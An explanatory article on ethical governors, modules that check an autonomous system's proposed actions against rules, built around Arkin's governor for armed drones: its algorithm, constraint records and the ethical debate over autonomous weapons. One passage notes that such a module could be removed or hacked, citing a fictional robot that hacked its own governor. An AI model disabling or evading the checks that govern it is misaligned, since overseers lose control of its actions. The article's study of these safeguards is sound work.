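# Ethical governors for autonomous systems

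## What is an ethical governor?

An ethical governor is a separate module that checks an autonomous system's proposed actions against explicit rules and can block or change those actions before they happen. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his group built the first well-known one between 2007 and 2009, for armed drones. In one of their computer simulations, an uncrewed aircraft flies over a zone where its orders allow attacks and identifies a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Its control software generates a command to attack them, which must pass through the governor before it reaches the weapons. The governor has a rule against attacking targets near cultural landmarks, which in the simulation include cemeteries. It blocks the command and reports which rule applied, and the aircraft continues its mission.

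The aircraft in this example is the governed system, the robot or software agent whose actions the governor checks. The system submits its plan first and acts only if the governor approves it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) similarly defines a rule-based governor as a module that allows or disallows an action depending on whether it would break a pre-existing rule.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, define the same job in set notation. Let P be the set of all responses the robot can make, and U the set of unethical lethal responses within P. The governor must ensure that no response ρ in U takes effect. If the controller proposes such a ρ, the governor replaces it with either the null response ø, in which nothing happens, or an acceptable alternative. It then notifies the planning software, so that the robot can replan, and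 advises the human operator. Because U contains only lethal responses, the definition doesn't cover any other kind of misconduct.

The ethical governor is named after James Watt's steam engine governor, which had two weighted arms that spun with the engine. As the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine again. Arkin and colleagues borrow the idea of keeping a machine within limits fixed in advance, but their limits are ethical. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has attacked this comparison. Arkin's group calls the module a "bolt-on component" because it sits between the robot's existing control software and its actuators, the motors or weapons that carry out commands. They put it there so that every lethal command has to pass a separate check before it is carried out.

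### The governor's place in the control loop

Robots work in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, write the loop as two equations. At each time step t, the system receives an observation oₜ and updates its internal state of memory and beliefs, bₜ = u(bₜ₋₁, oₜ). A policy π, which may be hand-written or learned, then picks an action, aₜ = π(bₜ). This action goes straight to the actuators unless the system has a governor, in which case it is only a proposal.

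Evidential reasoning turns sensor readings and background data into true-or-false statements that the governor's rules can use to judge a proposal. The rule about cultural landmarks has the logical form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", and the prohibition applies when both statements are true. Wrong evidence can cause errors even when the rules are sound. If the map data omit the cemetery, the governor treats the second statement as false and permits an attack it should have blocked, which is a missed violation. Wrong evidence can also lead the governor to block an acceptable action, which is a false alarm.

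A governor does not have to be at the end of the chain. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, compare a module placed in front of the decision-making part with one placed beside it. A module in front passes on only permissible options, so the decision-making part never considers the others, but evaluating every potential action takes a lot of processing. A module beside the decision-making part acts as a "moral judge" that approves or rejects suggested actions. This needs less computing, but someone could remove or hack the module while the rest of the system keeps working. They develop this point through Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, science fiction narrated by a security robot that has hacked its own governor module.

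Arkin's governor makes this kind of yes-or-no check. In Weng's interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin distinguishes it from another part of his architecture, ethical behavioural control, which builds constraints into each of the robot's behaviours before any command reaches the governor. GRACE, the design by Jahn and colleagues, applies constraints both before and after the system chooses an action. One module determines which types of action are permissible and passes them to the decision-making part, and a guard then checks the specific action chosen.

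Blocking is the simplest intervention, but a governor can also adjust an action. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, place a filter between policy and actuators that replaces the proposed action u₀ with the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(x, u).

The squared term measures how far the filter departs from the proposal in state x. Ψ is a weighted sum of the amounts by which the action violates each norm, and equals zero when it violates none. The number η sets how heavily violations count. The filter makes a small correction where Arkin's governor would veto the action. But if η is small, the minimum can still lie at an action that breaks a norm, because the filter weighs violations against staying close to the proposal, which Arkin's prohibitions do not allow.

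Software engineers call the general technique runtime enforcement. A runtime enforcer monitors a system while it operates and intervenes to keep it within a written specification. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) contrast this with runtime verification, which only monitors. Their enforcer adds a second loop around the robot's own. This second loop monitors the robot and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using a stored model of the rules throughout.

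### Prohibitions, obligations and the laws of war

Each rule in a governor is a constraint, either a prohibition, which forbids an action, or an obligation, which requires one. Deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, gives these rules a formal notation. Arkin told Weng that deontic logic is attractive because it is transparent, since a system that reasons this way can explain its decision to a person afterwards and a neural network cannot. His governor uses both kinds of constraint, and releases a weapon only if no prohibition applies and an obligation calls for force. In a care robot, an obligation may be as modest as alerting a nurse when an exercise has hurt a patient.

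For weapons, the constraints come from the laws of war and rules of engagement. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on armed conflict, with the Geneva Conventions of 1949 at their core. Rules of engagement are a commander's orders for one operation on when force may or must be used. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues note in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* that military lawyers help to draft these orders and that they must comply fully with the laws of war. An order can therefore narrow what the law permits, for instance by confining attacks to a marked zone, but cannot widen it.

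Discrimination means distinguishing people and objects that may lawfully be attacked from those that may not. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked. Arkin's governor depends on this ability. Arkin and colleagues explicitly assume that machines will be able to discriminate accurately, but concede that in most situations this was beyond the state of the art when they wrote.

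Proportionality requires that expected harm to civilians not be excessive relative to the military advantage sought. This means comparing two unlike quantities, and Nallur holds that no known ethical governor could make that inference. Arkin and colleagues define the principle differently, as avoiding more force than the objective needs. Their version is easier to compute, and it leaves out weighing civilian harm, which is what makes the rule hard.

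### Why designers narrow the context of use

Every set of constraints has a context of use, meaning the setting, task and people for which its designers wrote it. Arkin deliberately kept his small. He told Weng that his group never tried to capture all the laws of war, and that such systems belong in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and in high-intensity war between states rather than counter-insurgency. Designers select the laws that matter in each setting. A robot clearing a room needs rules against shooting civilians or anyone who has surrendered, while an aircraft needs rules about zones and cultural property. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin calls the aim "bounded morality" and lists translating treaties and battlefield ethics into machine-usable form among the daunting problems that remain.

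General morality is hard to treat this way, for reasons Arkin gives in a volume on autonomous weapons from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017). Ethical codes are abstract, and their conditions are imprecise and change meaning with context. The actions they recommend may be too vague to carry out even when the rule plainly applies, and when two rules conflict, it is often unclear which should take priority. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, add that there is no consensus on the nature of morality or on its key values.

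War is one of the easier places to start with ethical governors because states have already agreed on a written code. Arkin and colleagues found ordinary predicate logic sufficient for their weapons rules, since the laws of war are fairly clear about what they forbid or require. The researchers expected health care and close human relationships to need deeper reasoning.

A narrow context makes it possible to list the rules, test them and explain them. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules, which outside experts helped to refine, for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. A nurse could read all nine in a few minutes and object to one of them. The team tested the system in simulation and on a real robot. A rule can also have a scope, such as "training time", and the robot evaluates the rule only within that scope.

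Nallur calls an agent "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, but points out that a designer who fixes the rules beforehand can provide only for the situations he or she anticipated. He proposes writing separate ethics for separate domains, because people expect different conduct from a vehicle and from a health-care robot. Jahn and colleagues doubt that any fixed list of rules can suffice for general-purpose systems. In GRACE, a person or committee called the "moral advisor" therefore corrects the system case by case, each time giving a reason that the system can apply to similar cases later. This makes the system less dependent on the designer's foresight, but each correction comes after the mistake.

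### Training, safety devices and human approval

Developers shape the behaviour of language models mainly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly; in constitutional AI, they train it against a written list of principles. Both methods put values into the same network that pursues the task. Jahn and colleagues call this "flattening" and object that it hides the norm behind a decision, so nobody can contest the norm or test it separately. Keeping the norms outside the policy avoids this problem. *Formal Raising* (2026) demonstrates the idea in a short C program. Each action carries six true-or-false marks, for example whether it involves a deliberate lie or endangers human life, and a separate table lists the ethical properties with their priorities. A designer can edit the table without changing the comparison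 engine. Deciding which marks an action deserves is a separate and often harder problem.

Making the governor a separate module also doesn't guarantee that people can read the reasons for its decisions. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a governor for a robot arm built around a small language model trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts. The threshold for stopping the arm is explicit, but the judgement of what is unsafe is encoded in trained weights, much as in the systems that Jahn and colleagues criticise. The two approaches can also be combined, since training affects what a system proposes and a governor limits what it carries out.

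Physical safety devices use different information from ethical governors. A collision stop halts a robot arm when a sensor registers contact or a person too close, whatever the task. The governor of Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut reads a description of the task in words, then lets the arm proceed or moves it to a safe pose. Because it does not sense hazards, it would allow a harmless instruction even if someone's hand lay in the way, so the arm still needs its collision stop. De Sanctis and colleagues draw a similar boundary in their rehabilitation robot, whose basic programming handles severe physical trouble in a patient, outside the ethical rules.

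Human approval means that a person confirms each action before it happens. With a governor, people decide earlier, when they write the rules and define the mission, and the module applies those decisions unattended. Arkin's chapter for UNODA adopts a definition of lethal autonomy as attacking a selected target "without human initiation nor confirmation". He maintains that a human is still in the loop at the highest level, because commanders set the mission. This is a weak sense of "in the loop", since a commander who set the mission hours earlier has not seen the cemetery.

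The argument for giving up case-by-case human approval is speed. Nallur gives the example of emergency vehicles choosing hospitals and routes after a large accident, where waiting for human decisions could slow the rescue. A designer can also combine human approval with a governor, so that a person reviews only the actions the governor has passed.

### From the 2007 report to the systems of 2026

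Research on ethical governors began with a 2007 technical report by Arkin. Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) quoted its conclusion that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision". A prototype and a book followed in 2009. In his final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin described the result as an artificial "conscience". There is some dispute over who came first. Dennis and Fisher report that Arkin's group generally gets the credit for the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine, while Nallur traces rule-based governors to work in formal logic by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues in 2006.

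Civilian versions came next. In 2014 Alan Winfield's group in Bristol introduced the consequence engine, which simulates and scores the outcome of each possible action. By 2017 Arkin's group had adapted its governor to mediate between Parkinson's patients and their carers. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) addresses the vulnerabilities of robots that run on language models. It presents RoboGuard, which checks their plans against rules that a designer set beforehand.

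GRACE, which has an AI therapist as its worked example, appeared in January 2026. The robot-arm governor followed in March, the rehabilitation robot's enforcer (SLEEC@run.time) in April, and the correcting filter of *Mechanical Conscience* in May. In September, *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) described a gate with fixed thresholds that rejects risky instructions to a robot or asks for clarification. The C program of *Formal Raising* appeared in October.

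## Why did Arkin propose one for weapons, and does his argument hold?

Arkin traces his interest in the question to 2004, when a symposium on robot ethics introduced him to the Geneva Conventions. He told Weng that robots were starting to leave the laboratory, and that he thought their builders shared responsibility for the consequences. In 2006 the US Army Research Office began to fund his work on robots that can kill. The three-year project aimed to find out what people thought of such robots and to build software that kept them within the laws of war and their rules of engagement.

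Arkin reports that 56% of respondents to the opinion survey, which ran online until October 2007, found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, whether in open warfare or in covert operations. Two-thirds wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier. Respondents saw saving soldiers' lives as the clearest benefit and the risk to civilians as the main concern. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a lot of computer experience, so we can't infer much about the public at large from these percentages. Still, Arkin had a lot of persuading to do, because he was about to argue that armed robots could protect civilians.

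Three conference papers followed Arkin's 2007 technical report in early 2008. *Governing lethal behavior* (Arkin, 2008) gave the motivation and philosophy, and the other two covered the formalism and the architecture. The book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, came out in May 2009. The project was small, and its final report lists a staff of three graduate students at half time and Arkin at a tenth of his time. It ended around 2010 with a prototype that had run only in simulation.

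### A comparison with human soldiers

In 2008 Arkin told *The New York Times* that his hypothesis was that intelligent robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". The argument behind it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Soldiers break the laws of war often enough to leave room for improvement.
2. A machine need not act from fear, anger or a wish to survive.
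3. For a narrow mission, the relevant rules are explicit enough to encode.
4. Machines will eventually tell lawful targets from unlawful ones at least as well as soldiers do.
5. A machine governed by those rules could therefore cause fewer unlawful deaths than soldiers would on the same mission.

Arkin compares robots with human soldiers and doesn't expect them to be perfectly ethical in battle. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which takes his side, requires a robot to do better than the average human soldier. The objection that a machine will sometimes kill the wrong person therefore refutes him only if the machine does so more often than soldiers do.

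Arkin's argument is also conditional. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he calls his research "baby-steps" and does not claim to have a system that an army could field. He adds that the robot must still perform its mission as well as soldiers would. Without that requirement, the comparison with soldiers would be trivial, since a robot that never fired would break no prohibition.

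Arkin has changed his measure of success. His earlier papers compare how well robots and soldiers comply with the laws of war, whereas Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, makes civilian casualties the threshold. Because the law allows some civilian deaths in an attack on a military target, a force could break the law less often and still kill more civilians if it carried out more attacks.

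### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a report on US troops. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Army Surgeon General's office set up the team at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, mainly to assess mental health. The team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006 and collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. The questionnaires covered ethics for the first time that year.

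Arkin lists twelve findings. About 10% of the troops reported mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops thought all non-combatants should count as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not say they would.

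The published figures don't quite match. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13% of soldiers in the same survey had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. It also found that 44% were willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent, while Arkin's figure implies 55%. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who said that troops with such thoughts had not acted on them. That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreating someone.

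Arkin needs to know how often soldiers kill unlawfully, but the survey's published questions about respondents' own conduct cover only insults, property damage, blows and bending the rules of engagement. Warner and colleagues explain that the questions were deliberately mild and somewhat subjective, to encourage honest answers. Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans, in which all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. These figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, so they don't give a rate of unlawful killing either.

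The evidence is better on what drives misconduct. In the 2006 survey, angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, and losing a team member was associated with more violations. Warner and colleagues later studied 421 soldiers from one infantry brigade and found that combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Each extra point on a combat exposure scale from 0 to 45 multiplied the odds of mistreating a non-combatant by 1.07, so ten points roughly doubled them. Post-traumatic stress did not predict mistreatment after they controlled for combat exposure. These findings fit Arkin's view that the battlefield itself makes people behave worse.

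But the study also counts against Arkin's pessimism about soldiers. He had concluded that it was unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. In the winter of 2007–2008, leaders in this brigade held 60-to-90-minute discussions with their subordinates based on film clips, including a village search from *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers who answered the questions before the training with the 421 who answered about three months after it.

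| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hitting or kicking a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Seeing a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Willingness to report such mistreatment | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Approval of torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance (p = 0.093), but the other changes in the table are statistically significant. The researchers could not randomise the training or follow individuals over time. Soldiers who have just heard their commanders discuss misconduct may also be more reluctant to admit to it. But more time in Iraq generally went with worse conduct, so the passage of time is unlikely to explain the improvement. If an hour or so of discussion helps this much, training can raise the standard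 a machine has to beat. A fair trial would compare the machine with well-trained soldiers, and the survey can provide data only on the soldiers.

### What a machine would leave out

Arkin gives six reasons to expect better conduct from machines than from soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target's identity. It may have better sensors than a soldier, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It does not feel anger or panic, which can cloud a soldier's judgement. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this tendency as a likely factor when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report violations by all sides, and its presence might deter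 some of them.

The freedom to hold fire is the most persuasive of these. Arkin bases a tactic on it called "first-do-no-harm", in which the robot takes on risk to protect the civilians around it. It can wait for a better view where a frightened soldier might shoot. Yet a remotely piloted drone already has much of this advantage, since its pilot may be as far away as Nevada. Arkin himself points to well-documented abuses of drones with a human operator directly in charge, so taking the operator out of danger was evidently not enough to prevent them.

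In the drone example, a governor could just as well check a human operator's command to fire, and Arkin (2015) says he would welcome ethical advisory systems for human soldiers. Some opponents of autonomous weapons want research money spent on this kind of help for human decision-makers. Sensors, data fusion and a rule against firing near a cemetery would all be useful even if a person still decided on each attack. Much of Arkin's case therefore supports using a governor whether or not the weapon is autonomous. The case for autonomy itself rests on speed and on missions in which the robot loses contact with its operator.

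The campaign group Human Rights Watch made a different objection in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. It argued that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them, and that compassion in particular stops people from killing civilians. Arkin himself cites a Second World War interview study in which only 15% of the men had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had had the opportunity. He takes this as a sign that soldiers lacked "offensive spirit", but it may also reflect a reluctance to kill. Historians have since disputed the figure, but if such reluctance was anywhere near that common, an emotionless machine would lack a common restraint on killing. Arkin can reply that the governor's prohibitions serve the same purpose as compassion wherever the law demands restraint. They would not reproduce the mercy of a soldier who spares someone the law allows him to shoot.

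Replacing soldiers with robots would also leave some causes of war crimes in place. Arkin lists revenge, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in killing, which would not affect a robot. But he also lists unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to define, and pressure from above for a high body count. These would remain because people would still write the robot's orders and describe its targets.

### Human judgement and proportionality

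In its 2012 report, Human Rights Watch also doubted that machines could judge what people intend. In the report's best-known example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. A human soldier can recognise that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, but a machine might register two armed figures and a third person running towards it.

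Arkin answered that asserting something is impossible does not prove it, and he gave supersonic aircraft and space stations as counterexamples. He also charged the group with inconsistency. In 2003 it had called the use of precision-guided munitions in cities a moral imperative because they spare civilians, and he thought a robot that spared more civilians should get the same endorsement. This argument has some force against a permanent ban, but the comparison is uneven because armies already had guided munitions and could measure their accuracy, while the governed robot was a research aim.

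The two sides also disagree about what makes human control meaningful. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) concerns weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Arkin considers it enough that a person can override the robot while it operates. But an override only helps if someone notices the mistake in time, whereas control over individual attacks requires someone to consider each one beforehand.

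Proportionality is harder for Arkin. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, distinguishes the easy problem of picking the munition that will do the least collateral damage to an already chosen target from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all, given the civilians who may die. Arkin's governor helps with the easy problem. Sharkey thinks the hard one calls for human judgement about the particular situation, and Human Rights Watch agrees.

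Arkin told Weng that in his design a human assigns the military necessity of each target, so the robot never has to work out what destroying it is worth. This answers the objection fairly well for a short mission against a target whose value stays the same. It works less well when the value changes after the human has assigned it, for instance if the enemy unit that made a bridge worth destroying has already crossed it. How long a robot can safely rely on an old valuation is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between missions.

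Whether a machine could make the valuation itself is only partly an empirical question. Researchers could ask experienced commanders and an AI model to assess the same cases and see how far they agree. But commanders disagree with one another, so there is no agreed set of correct answers to test the model against. Agreement with most commanders would show that the model imitates their judgements well, but it would not persuade someone who believes that the law requires a responsible person to do the weighing.

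### Telling combatants from civilians

Sharkey's other main objection was about discrimination between civilians and combatants. He argued that sensors can detect a person, but the law contains no definition of a civilian that programmers could use. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants, so soldiers have to rely on common sense. Sharkey warned that giving a machine enough common sense and situational awareness might prove computationally intractable, and he saw no research results that suggested otherwise.

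Arkin conceded much of this. In his 2013 paper, he listed target discrimination and recognising people who are out of the fight through wounds or surrender among the "profound technological challenges", and expected success "not soon and not easily". His main reply is to limit the situations in which robots are used, since a robot is less likely to meet civilians in a war between states than in a counter-insurgency. In his 2017 chapter for UNODA, he estimated that ethical autonomy was "a decade or two away" from use on the battlefield.

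The doubt about machines' common sense is weaker now than when it was raised. In 2026, general-purpose AI models can describe a photographed street scene, infer what the people in it are probably doing, and identify a gun in a child's hand as looking like a toy. Human Rights Watch's example depended on this kind of inference, so it would now be a mistake to rest the case against Arkin on the claim that no machine can make it.

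The remaining question is how reliable such a weapon would be in war. It has to work with poor images and little time, against enemies who disguise themselves and may try to fool its software, and even a low error rate matters when most of the people in view are civilians. Legal status also isn't always visible. A better camera won't show whether a man in ordinary clothes belongs to an armed group. Soldiers have the same difficulty, so the right test of Arkin's claim is to give soldiers and machines the same scenes and information, then count how often each mistakes civilians for combatants and combatants for civilians. Good performance on ordinary photographs is a reason to run that test, but it doesn't predict the result.

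### What would remain if machines obeyed the law perfectly

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that he came to see the focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". An objection that depends on machines making errors gets weaker as the machines improve. Russell worries most about scale, since a few people could launch a very large number of weapons that need no operators. A governor offers little protection against this, because anyone planning a massacre would leave it out.

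The philosopher Ryan Tonkens replied directly to Arkin in 2012. He sympathised with Arkin's motive and agreed that any such robots ought to behave ethically, but he disputed the step from "better than soldiers" to "we should use them". He argued that there are reasons against deploying the robots even where the ethical gains seem large enough to make deployment a duty. Arkin does take that step, though cautiously, writing that if robots came to outperform soldiers there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use them. Better conduct than soldiers is surely a strong reason to use robots, but it creates a duty only if nothing else could achieve the same gain with fewer moral drawbacks. The results of ethics training suggest that some alternatives have few drawbacks.

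The objection from human dignity applies even when the robot chooses a lawful target and hits nobody else. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but he defends the intuition that something is still deeply wrong with it. He argues that even enemies in war owe each other some recognition as human beings, and that an army withholds this recognition when it leaves the decision to kill to a machine.

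Arkin's defenders can answer that mines, artillery and long-range missiles already kill people whom nobody has looked at. They can also cite the Iraq survey, in which fewer than half of the troops agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, as evidence that a human decision won't necessarily be respectful. Sparrow's side can respond that a soldier is at least capable of giving the recognition he owes, and that we can blame him when he doesn't. Arkin's proposal would also benefit civilians, fewer of whom would die, while the objection about dignity mostly concerns the enemy soldiers whom the robot may lawfully kill. Saving civilians doesn't obviously settle what the army owes those soldiers, and measuring error rates won't settle it either.

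Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, note that most defenders of these weapons argue from consequences, as Arkin does. They think this leaves the defence vulnerable, because the leading objections are based on what each person is owed and not on the total number of lives saved or lost. Their own defence is also based on what each person is owed. It asks whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and concludes that some could. If Simpson and Müller are right, a supporter of autonomous weapons doesn't first have to show that they would save lives overall.

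Total civilian deaths are uncertain because they depend on how often states use the weapons. If robots halve the deaths per attack, but a government that no longer risks its own soldiers orders three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half, even if every attack is lawful. Arkin includes a lower threshold for going to war in his list of counterarguments and believes there are good answers to it. Like Sharkey's objection, this one is empirical, but improving the robot will not resolve it because it concerns how governments behave.

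### A moratorium instead of a ban

Arkin has never asked armies to deploy autonomous weapons soon. In 2013 he backed the call by the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions for a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards. Arkin repeated this in 2015, arguing that a pre-emptive ban would ignore a moral duty to use technology against the atrocities and mistakes of human soldiers. He wanted the robots to fight alongside soldiers, not replace them. By 2020 he was arguing that the technology should not be released into war until it has shown humanitarian benefits, and should be banned if it turns out that it cannot reduce harm to civilians.

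In 2013 Arkin also preferred a moratorium because he thought a ban would be unenforceable, citing Pope Innocent II's largely unsuccessful ban on the crossbow in 1139. But states that would ignore a ban could ignore a moratorium too. The better reason is that a moratorium can end when the evidence comes in. However, the 2015 version covers development as well as deployment, and it's hard to see how anyone could demonstrate a benefit without developing the weapon first. The 2020 version avoids this problem by letting research continue and holding back only the release. Neither version specifies how far a machine must outperform soldiers or who would run the trial.

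## How does Arkin's governor decide whether a weapon may fire?

Arkin's governor lets a weapon fire only if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation requires the attack. The expected harm to civilians must also stay within a limit that rises with the target's military importance.

Arkin developed the prototype in 2009 with Patrick Ulam, a graduate student, and Brittany Duncan, an undergraduate. It runs in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions, and governs a simulated fixed-wing drone. Arkin told the Army Research Office that the group ran the simulations to test whether the design was feasible.

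### From sensor readings to true-or-false statements

A proposed attack comes from the drone's behavioural controller, the software that turns sensor readings into actions. Arkin describes the controller's output with the equation

ρ = C(G · B(S)).

S stands for the stimuli the robot has detected and B for its behaviours. Each behaviour produces a response to a stimulus, and G stands for the weights on those responses. The function C combines the weighted responses into a single response, ρ. In the simulations, the group set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have something to block. They expected a real system to have restraints in its behaviours as well.

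Each stimulus is a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" or "non-combatant" and λ is the perception software's certainty that the class is right. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If λ falls below τ, the response is ø, meaning the robot does nothing. For example, if the threshold for combatants is 0.9 and the software classes a group of people as combatants with a certainty of 0.85, the group is not eligible for attack, but the robot can move to get a better view and try again.

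Once λ reaches the threshold τ, the governor records "TargetDiscriminated" as true, and the rules treat a target at 0.91 exactly like one at 0.99. If the software is 95% certain that ten people are combatants, and that figure is accurate, an attack has a 5% chance of killing ten civilians. That averages half a civilian death per attack, which the governor's later estimate of civilian harm leaves out because it counts all ten as combatants. A commander can reduce this risk by raising τ, but the drone will then pass up more lawful targets.

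The governor's evidence generator describes the rest of the situation in the same true-or-false form, using the sensor readings, the proposed response, mission data such as the boundaries of the area, and any intelligence that arrives over the military's data network. A statement might be that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission's orders allow attacks), that it is a muster (a gathering of soldiers), or that it is close to a medical facility.

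The generator posts these statements on a "blackboard", a shared store that the rule-checking part of the governor can read. The generator recomputes them each time the controller proposes a response. The governor may therefore block an attack now but allow it a minute later if the target has left the protected place.

### The constraint record and the two memories

The governor stores each constraint as a record with several fields. The rule about cultural landmarks looks like this:

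| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The format also has a classification field, which sorts constraints into groups such as discrimination or proportionality, so that the governor can process them in order. Only the type, the activity flag and the logical form determine whether a constraint blocks an attack. The origin and the two descriptions let the system give an operator a readable reason for its decision.

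A military lawyer can check the full description without knowing formal logic, but the governor acts on the logical form. In this record, the description bans attacks on cultural property, while the logical form blocks any attack on an identified target near such property, even one that would leave the property undamaged. This mismatch makes the drone more cautious, but a similar one in another record could make it less cautious, and the lawyer would have to read the logical form to notice.

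The governor has two stores for these records. Long-term memory contains the laws of war and standing rules of engagement, which persist from mission to mission. Changing the laws of war requires "two-key" permission. Short-term memory contains the rules of engagement for the current mission. Operators can switch a constraint off through its activity flag. The constraint marshaller collects the active constraints from both stores and passes them to the constraint interpreter, which tests them against the statements on the blackboard.

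Prohibitions can come from the laws of war or from rules of engagement, but obligations come only from rules of engagement. The drone's reason to attack therefore always comes from its commanders, and the law can only prohibit an attack.

### The permission algorithm

Arkin's formal condition is that ρ ∉ U for every response ρ that the robot carries out, where U is the set of unethical lethal responses. Arkin counts a lethal response as unethical only if it violates a constraint that the designers have derived from the laws of war and rules of engagement. If the designers forget a rule, the governor can therefore permit attacks that only this rule would have blocked and still satisfy the formal condition.

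The algorithm runs through these steps:

1. Check that the drone has authority to use lethal force, that the attack has a military purpose and that someone has assumed responsibility for it.
2. Check that the certainty of the identification has reached the threshold.
3. Test every active prohibition. If any of them is true, block the attack.
4. Test the active obligations. If none of them is true, do not attack, and continue the mission.
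5. Search for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm within the limit. If there are none, do not attack.
6. Attack with the weapon and position that the search has found.

In logical notation, the drone may fire only if

A ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ R.

A stands for the three preconditions in step 1, each F for a prohibition, each O for an obligation, and R for a successful search. Under this formula, a drone with no obligations in memory can never fire, because none of the O terms can be true. If it has no prohibitions in memory, step 3 blocks nothing. Leaving out an obligation therefore prevents the commander from carrying out an attack, while leaving out a prohibition may lead to civilian deaths.

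The same asymmetry applies to missing evidence. The drone needs evidence that the target is an enemy before it fires, but it doesn't need evidence that there is no cemetery nearby. A more cautious design could require evidence that each protected kind of place is absent, but it would refuse many lawful attacks wherever the maps were poor.

The obligation in step 4 is unusual because the law requires only that an attack be permissible. Arkin (2014), in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, states that "Permissibility alone is inadequate" and that rules of engagement and mission requirements determine where and when the robot must use lethal force. A drone therefore does not fire on a lawful target that nobody has ordered it to attack. How much restraint this adds depends on the wording of the obligation. One of the prototype's obligations is that "Enemy convoys must be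 engaged", which covers every convoy of sufficient importance and so excludes very little.

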